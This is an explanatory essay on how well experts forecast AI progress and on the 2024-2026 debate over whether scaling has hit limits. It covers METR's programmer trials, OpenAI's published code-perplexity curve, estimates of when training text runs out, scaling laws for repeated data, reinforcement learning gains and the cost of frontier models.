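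METR found a similar error in a field where the forecasters should have had better information. In early 2025 it recruited 16 experienced programmers to complete 246 tasks on software projects they knew well, and decided at random whether they could use AI on each task. Economists predicted that AI would cut the time needed by 39 per cent, machine-learning experts predicted 38 per cent, and the programmers predicted 24 per cent. The tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI, with a confidence interval of 2 to 39 per cent. Afterwards, the programmers still believed that AI had cut their time by 20 per cent.

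The trial covered a small group using the tools available over a few months. In February 2026 METR reported on a second experiment with newer tools. Programmers returning from the first trial took an estimated 18 per cent less time with AI, with a range from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more. Newly recruited programmers took 4 per cent less, with a range from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more. METR considered these estimates unreliable and the savings probably too low, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI and did not submit the tasks where it would help most. The experts who forecast in 2025 that AI would save time may therefore have been right about the direction but too early.

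### Do experts underestimate scores and overestimate effects?

These cases suggest that experts underestimate benchmark scores, as in the MATH, MMLU and olympiad forecasts, and overestimate practical effects, as in the forecasts about dictation, radiologists, cars and programmers. In the same contest's climate forecasts, participants also overestimated how quickly hydrogen and carbon capture would spread, which suggests that overestimating practical effects is not peculiar to AI.

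Forecasters have sometimes expected too much progress, as they did on altered photographs in 2022 and on software repairs in 2025. A 2021 analysis of 64 AI questions on Metaculus, cited by Open Philanthropy (2023), found weak, inconclusive evidence that people had expected progress to be faster than it was. Most of the large underestimates were in forecasts from 2021 to 2023 about language models, when methods were changing and there were few results to extrapolate from. By 2025 forecasters had several years of scores and did much better.

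Practical effects sometimes exceeded forecasts, and revenue is the clearest example. Companies and individuals paid AI developers nearly twice as much as an unusually optimistic group had predicted, though paying for a tool doesn't prove that it saves time, as METR's study of programmers showed. The same respondents gave only a 30 per cent chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the risk that its models could help people make biological and similar weapons, but it did.

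The amount of change a forecast requires outside the computer explains the errors better than whether the forecast concerned benchmark scores or real-world effects. A laboratory can raise a benchmark score by itself, and a customer can buy a subscription in a minute. Replacing a radiologist requires the cooperation of regulators, insurers and hospitals, and a driverless taxi has to handle every street it enters. Habits matter too. *Progress and Prospects for Spoken Language Technology* (Moore, Li and Liao, 2016) found that ordinary people were more optimistic about speech technology than experts were, yet most users still preferred typing to talking. Better speech recognition alone would therefore not have fulfilled the prediction that people would write mainly by voice.

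### Selection, hindsight and wording

Selective examples can make experts look either too optimistic or too pessimistic. Simon's forecast and the astrophysicist Piet Hut's are both famous because they failed. Hut told *The New York Times* in 1997 that it might be a hundred years before a computer beat humans at Go, and a computer beat one of the world's best players in 2016. People rarely repeat forecasts that were roughly right. The contests and surveys avoid this problem because their organisers published the questions before anyone knew the answers. But Steinhardt's contest and the Persuasion Tournament both include MATH and MMLU, so their underestimates are largely the same evidence.

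Hindsight also makes old forecasts look clearer than they were. Hinton's distinction between reading images and doing a radiologist's job is reasonable, but he drew it after his five-year deadline had passed. The programmers in METR's study misjudged their own speed on tasks they had just finished, so memories of what people expected a decade ago deserve even more caution.

The wording of a question can change a forecast more than several years of events do. AI Impacts asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every task, and others when machines would be able to do every occupation. An occupation consists of tasks, so the answers should be similar, but in 2023 they were 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. The forecast wait for even odds on every task was 17 years when Grace and colleagues gave researchers probabilities and asked for years, but 34 when they gave years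 and asked for probabilities. Only 15 per cent of the researchers they contacted took part, and those who did may differ from the rest.

The LEAP panel had a similar problem. Its organisers described slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030 and asked which would fit best. A critic's post, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's* survey, objected that respondents could not answer "none of these", so someone who expected less than the slow scenario had to choose it anyway. The institute revised its report after further criticism of how it had presented the answers, according to comments on its *Introducing LEAP*.

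## 2024 to 2026: the dispute over whether scaling is reaching its limits

In November 2024, the press began reporting that scaling was producing disappointing results at the companies that did the most of it. The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, improved far less on GPT-4 than GPT-4 had on GPT-3, and that some employees doubted it was reliably better at programming. Bloomberg then described similar disappointments at Google and Anthropic. Both outlets relied mostly on unnamed insiders, and neither published a learning curve. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded that "there is no wall", but he didn't provide a learning curve either.

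OpenAI published one two years later. By then people were also arguing about how much training text was left, how useful a lower loss was, and whether anyone could afford to train the next model.

### The case for limits

Ilya Sutskever was a surprising sceptic, because in a 2014 conference talk he had promised success to anyone with enough data and a large enough network. In 2024, the same conference gave him an award for the work he had presented then, and he used his talk to say that "pre-training as we know it will unquestionably end". His reason was the limited supply of data. Computers keep getting faster, he said, but there is only one internet, and he compared its text to a fossil fuel. A month earlier, Reuters had reported him as making a different claim, that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued.

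Sara Hooker argued in *On the Slow Death of Scaling* (2025) that the relation between training compute and performance had become highly uncertain. She pointed out that small recent models often beat much larger, older ones. Developers also gain a lot from better data, from training small models on the output of large ones, and from letting a model compute for longer before it answers.

A small model can still take a lot of compute to train. Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters does better than GPT-3 with less than a twentieth of the parameters, but Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens. By the rule 6 × N × D, this took about 7 × 10²³ operations, more than twice as many as GPT-3. Some new models do beat old ones with less compute because their developers found a better method, but that method may still improve with more compute. Chinchilla beat a model four times its size, and developers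 then used its recipe to build larger models.

Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), which asks a panel of experts to assess the field every five years, reached a view close to Hooker's in November 2026, twelve days before OpenAI published its loss figures. Hooker and Peter Norvig, co-author of *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data*, were both on the twelve-member panel. According to *Stanford AI100 report* (Constantin, 2026), the panel credited scaling with the main advances of the past five years but found that new high-quality data was running short and that compute for the largest models cost too much. It expected the next phase to depend on smarter algorithms, smaller models and more time to reason, though it also wrote that its report would be out of date by the time anyone read it.

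Gary Marcus wrote in March 2022 that deep learning was hitting a wall. His recent argument is mostly about money. In *The great Generative AI unraveling* (2026), he says that training is ridiculously expensive, that models still follow instructions poorly, and that many studies find little return for the companies that use them. He concedes that the models may be improving, but doubts they will improve fast enough to justify trillions of dollars of investment.

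### Did the learning curve flatten?

On 22 November 2026, Pachocki published the log-perplexity of 13 OpenAI models on a fixed collection of the company's source code, which OpenAI had kept out of their training data. He was proposing that developers agree on common limits to loss and not cross them until they can monitor their models better. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026), a German news report, lists what he associated with some of the values, beginning with GPT-3.5's fluent conversation.

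| Model | Loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 |
| Model with groundbreaking results in mathematics | 0.76 | 2.1 |
| Range where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 |

Code is much more predictable than ordinary prose, so even GPT-3.5's average uncertainty about the next token was equivalent to a choice among fewer than three equally likely tokens.

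Cotra and Denain, writing for METR, fitted two straight lines to the losses by date. Until February 2026 the loss fell by about 0.022 a year, and after that by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. These rates correspond to cuts in perplexity of about 2 and 14 per cent a year. METR later put the speed-up at four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend.

The flat stretch partly supports the press reports of 2024. Mowshowitz sees little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released almost three years later. The exception is GPT-4.5, which the press had called Orion. Its loss was similar to that of GPT-5.5, a 2026 model. The larger run had therefore improved prediction, so OpenAI's staff must have been disappointed by something else, such as how little the improvement helped with programming.

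OpenAI's chart plots loss against date rather than data or compute. Raschka takes the figures as proof that pretraining is not plateauing, but still wants to see loss plotted against training compute, which could change the interpretation. In the formula that OpenAI's researchers published in 2020, loss is proportional to compute to the power −0.05. If that exponent held for OpenAI's code, cutting the loss from 0.91 to 0.76 would take (0.91/0.76)²⁰, or about 37 times as much compute. If OpenAI kept its pretraining compute roughly constant until the end of 2025 and then raised it 37-fold within a year, the chart would show loss barely moving and then plunging. The same models would lie on one unbroken curve when plotted against compute, with neither a plateau nor an acceleration.

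Something like this may have happened at OpenAI. In *gw's Shortform*, a comment on the METR analysis, gw (2026), a pseudonymous user of the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. In March 2026, close to the break in METR's analysis, OpenAI finished a model code-named Spud. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described it as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On gw's account, OpenAI fixed its problems, applied the improvements it had accumulated and used computers it already had. A jump of this kind can't happen every year. METR's two rates average about 0.05 a year over the four years to late 2026, and if gw is right, that average would be a better guide to the future than 0.156.

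gw also attributes the jump partly to better algorithms, since two years of research went into it. AI systems may also have begun to speed up the research. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) reports that Pachocki thinks another burst of pretraining advances could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing to the discoveries. We can't separate these causes using only the dates of 13 models. OpenAI would have to publish the compute behind each model and how much the new methods achieve at equal compute.

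Anthropic's loss curve is more helpful evidence. Kaplan, who had led the work on the 2020 formulas before he co-founded Anthropic, published it on 4 December. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, gives METR's reading of the curve. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear than OpenAI's because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat. The companies used different test data, so the levels are not comparable. But if pretraining had reached a general limit in 2024, Anthropic's loss should have levelled off too. Its continued decline suggests that the stagnation was specific to OpenAI, as gw believes.

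Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed how its models split text into tokens, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that the chart does not correct for this. If each new token held 5 per cent more text (an invented figure), the loss per token of an equally good model would rise by 5 per cent, from 0.91 to about 0.96, which would hide a real improvement of 0.05. The change could therefore make progress during the flat years look smaller than it was, but it can't explain a drop in 2026 because it was made in 2024.

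The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve comes from the test material, since developers have been training their models on more and more code. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov measured 19 openly available models on code, web pages and miscellaneous text, all newer than the models' training data. Results for the three kinds of text agreed closely, which makes Ord's explanation less likely. OpenAI could still be a special case, because it tests on a collection of its own code, which it admits is small.

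The floor, the lowest loss a model can reach, is also unknown. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, list this among four difficulties that Pachocki himself named. If the floor for OpenAI's code were 0.6, the drop from 0.91 to 0.76 would have removed almost half of the reducible loss, and the next range on Pachocki's list would remove about half of what remains. If the floor were 0.3, the same drop would have removed a quarter. Measurements from the upper part of the curve fit both floors, as with the three invented learning curves in the first section.

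The evidence on the shape of the curve is against the 2024 view that pretraining had stopped improving. It doesn't show that returns to compute have increased, because outsiders don't know how much compute was used.

### How long the text will last

In 2022 Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated that developers would probably run out of high-quality text before 2026. In 2024 they put the usable stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion, and expected developers to have used all of it between 2026 and 2032. Their date was later because carefully filtered web pages had turned out to be as good for training as books and scientific papers, and because developers could use the same text several times.

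Even a tenfold error in the estimated stock of text would change the date when developers run out by less than two years, if their datasets keep growing by a factor of 3.7 a year. Starting from DeepSeek-V4's 33 trillion tokens, datasets would reach 100 trillion tokens in about ten months, 300 trillion in 20 months and 1,000 trillion in just over two and a half years. This supports Sutskever's claim that the supply of new text could not keep up.

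How much the shortage hurts depends on what a developer gains from reading the same text again. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues measured this in 2023 with some 400 training runs. In their formula, U unique tokens that a model reads once and then R more times are worth as much as

U × [1 + k(1 − e^(−R/k))]

tokens of fresh text. The constant k, which they estimated at about 15.4, sets how quickly repetition loses its value. For a collection of one trillion tokens, the formula gives these results:

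| Passes over the text | Equivalent fresh text, trillion tokens | Value of the last pass, compared with fresh text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 2 | 2.0 | 97% |
| 4 | 3.7 | 85% |
| 8 | 6.6 | 66% |
| 16 | 10.6 | 39% |
| 40 | 15.2 | 8% |
| Unlimited | 16.4 | 0% |

Repeated text is nearly as good as new text for up to about four passes, but almost worthless after 40. The corrected Chinchilla formula implies that limited data adds roughly 0.085 to the loss after one pass, 0.053 after four, 0.036 after 16 and 0.031 after 40. The last 24 passes therefore lower the loss by only about 0.005, although they take more computing than the first 16 together.

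Even this formula is too kind to repetition, because it never lets the loss rise. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, trained hundreds of models with 15 million to a billion parameters, repeating the text up to 16 times, and found that many of them overfitted. The worry that Morgan and Bourlard took for common knowledge in 1989 returns once developers stop training on each token only once. The team's remedy is to treat repeated tokens as fresh in the Chinchilla formula and to add a penalty for overfitting. The simplest version of the penalty is

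P × R × N/U

where N is the number of parameters and P is a constant fitted to the results. Overfitting gets worse with more repetition, a larger model or less text.

One might conclude that a developer who is short of text should train a small model for a long time, but for a fixed compute budget the opposite holds. The budget is C = 6 × N × U × (1 + R), since the model reads the text 1 + R times. Solving this for N and inserting it into the penalty gives

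P × C/(6U²) × R/(1 + R)

The last factor is 2/3 for three passes and 9/10 for ten, so training a larger model for fewer passes reduces overfitting. It also reduces the loss that comes from having too few parameters. However, because of the term C/(6U²), doubling the compute without finding new text doubles the penalty, while doubling the text cuts it to a quarter.

Lovelace and colleagues tested their advice by training the model that each formula recommended for a dataset of 500 million unique tokens. The table gives each model's perplexity, with its size and number of passes over the data in brackets. Lovelace and colleagues derived their own recommendations from a more elaborate version of the penalty.

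| Formula | 10¹⁹ operations | 2 × 10¹⁹ operations |
|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla, with repeated text counted as fresh | 18.95 (390 million, 8) | 20.44 (700 million, 10) |
| Muennighoff and colleagues | 18.65 (550 million, 6) | 19.34 (950 million, 7) |
| Lovelace and colleagues | 18.48 (700 million, 5) | 17.73 (2.2 billion, 3) |

A laboratory that followed either of the older formulas would have doubled its compute and got a worse model. It could reasonably have reported that scaling had stopped working, even though a different balance between model size and repetition of the data would have cut perplexity by 4 per cent.

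Better training methods push the limit back further. One is weight decay, which pulls all the weights slightly towards zero at every step. Using ten times the standard amount reduced overfitting by about 70 per cent in these experiments. This is consistent with Peter Bartlett's 1997 argument that the size of the weights matters more than their number.

In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, Konwoo Kim and colleagues at Stanford asked how good a model could get from a fixed amount of text with unlimited computing. When they trained on 200 million tokens, they found that the best weight decay was about 30 times the usual value. With that setting, the loss kept falling as they enlarged the model. Training several models independently and averaging their predictions lowered it further. By extrapolating these gains to unlimited size, they estimated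 that their best method needed about a fifth as much text as an ordinary one to reach the same loss. A single model an eighth of the group's size, trained to imitate the group, kept 83 per cent of the benefit from averaging.

If such a saving held at the largest scale, a developer could use 300 trillion tokens as if they were 1,500 trillion, which would delay the shortage by about 15 months at current growth rates. But DeepSeek's collection is 165,000 times larger than the one Kim and colleagues used, and nobody has published a comparable experiment at that size. Their method also costs more money in exchange for needing less text.

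The sceptics are right that fresh human text will run short within a few years, but that doesn't mean pretraining must end then. Under the 2022 forecast, good text would run out before 2026, yet 2026 was the year OpenAI's loss fell fastest.

### What reinforcement learning added

OpenAI's models improved a great deal between GPT-4o and o3, although the two had about the same pretraining loss. Lorica gives their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) as 127 and 149. The index combines results from many benchmarks into one number, on a scale where Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 and GPT-5 has 150. The best models usually gain 16.6 points a year, so the 22-point gap equals about 16 months of progress.

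Much of the improvement came from reinforcement learning. A model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the steps that led to correct answers more likely. The model produces its own training material this way, which eases the shortage of human text wherever a program can check the answers. OpenAI's chart covers only pretraining, so it can't show these gains. Kaplan concludes that loss misses much of what makes models capable. According to Techkoll, he writes that large-scale reinforcement learning greatly raised the scores of Anthropic's models on measures such as the ECI but hardly changed their loss.

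OpenAI had released its first reasoning model two months before the press reports of November 2024. The reports may have described the company's pretraining fairly well, but anyone who used them to forecast AI progress was focusing on pretraining, which had stalled, and overlooking reasoning models.

Ivanov's data on 19 open reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026 allow a rough estimate of how much each part contributes. Ivanov fitted a formula that predicts a model's ECI score from its release date and the loss of its base model. Among models with the same loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year, so about 52 per cent of the improvement came from something other than better prediction, with an uncertainty range of 35 to 75 per cent. The rest was associated with lower loss. Ivanov is unsure whether this holds for closed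 models.

It is harder to explain why the sudden drop in OpenAI's loss had so little effect on measures of ability. Neither the ECI nor METR's index shows a break in early 2026. Three METR researchers offered a possible explanation on 5 December, in a note that METR describes as less thoroughly reviewed than its reports. They suggest that models also differ in how much they gain from using more output tokens to reason. Neither index limits how much a model can write, so a model that gets better at using longer reasoning scores higher even if its loss stays the same.

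As an invented example, suppose that better use of long answers adds 14 points a year to a company's score and better prediction adds 2. If each then adds 8, the index still rises in a straight line, by 16 points a year, even though prediction contributes four times as much as before. The METR researchers present this idea as a hypothesis, and there are at least two others. The fall in loss may reflect a skill at predicting OpenAI's code that the benchmarks hardly test. Or the indexes may be missing real gains. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

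Reinforcement learning may also have given each company a one-time acceleration. The blogger nostalgebraist noticed that OpenAI's ECI scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, and Anthropic's only in late 2025. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread of comments, the blogger suggests that both companies got the same boost from large-scale reinforcement learning at different times. If the whole industry had sped up twice, the best scores would now be rising four times as fast as before 2024, and they are not. Many people attribute Anthropic's later acceleration to AI agents that help with research, but such agents were much weaker in 2024, when OpenAI's scores sped up just as much. With so few models per company, the data are too noisy to decide between the two explanations.

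The gains from reinforcement learning may also be narrower than they look. Epoch AI found that abilities accelerated mainly in mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers. Its fourth measure showed no acceleration, though it covered only about a year of the period before reasoning models appeared. That measure was a set of unusual machine-learning tasks that allowed only five attempts and no outside tools. Marcus's complaint about reliability concerns ordinary company work, where checking an answer often takes as much effort as producing it.

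Lower loss still appears useful, in Ivanov's data and in the mathematical results Pachocki mentions. But it is only one source of improvement, and perhaps no longer a necessary one for some goals. Larsen and colleagues think further training alone could plausibly turn existing base models into superhuman AI researchers.

### Whether the next model is worth its price

The sceptics' case is strongest on cost. After releasing GPT-4.5 in February 2025, OpenAI charged developers 30 times as much per input token as for GPT-4o, and it ended their access to the model in less than five months. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than its predecessors, but too few customers found the difference worth the price. Marcus cites a report that the Claude 5.5 family alone cost $10 billion to develop. The AI100 panel found no effect of AI in macroeconomic data or in companies' returns, and concluded that AI "is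 not yet paying its way".

Marcus admits that investors have so far been more patient than he expected. In November 2026 he interpreted six-month falls of 29 per cent in Nvidia's share price and 35 per cent in Oracle's as signs that a bubble was bursting. But share prices reflect what buyers hope to earn, so they do not show whether the models will ever make that money.

Better methods make a given level of ability cheaper, as when Magic matched DeepSeek's larger model, but the most advanced models keep getting more expensive. A company that pays for the largest training run therefore gains a lead that competitors can soon match for much less money. Marcus predicted in 2023 that companies using similar techniques and data would end up in price wars with little profit. That could happen even if every further increase in scale lowers models' loss exactly as the formulas predict.
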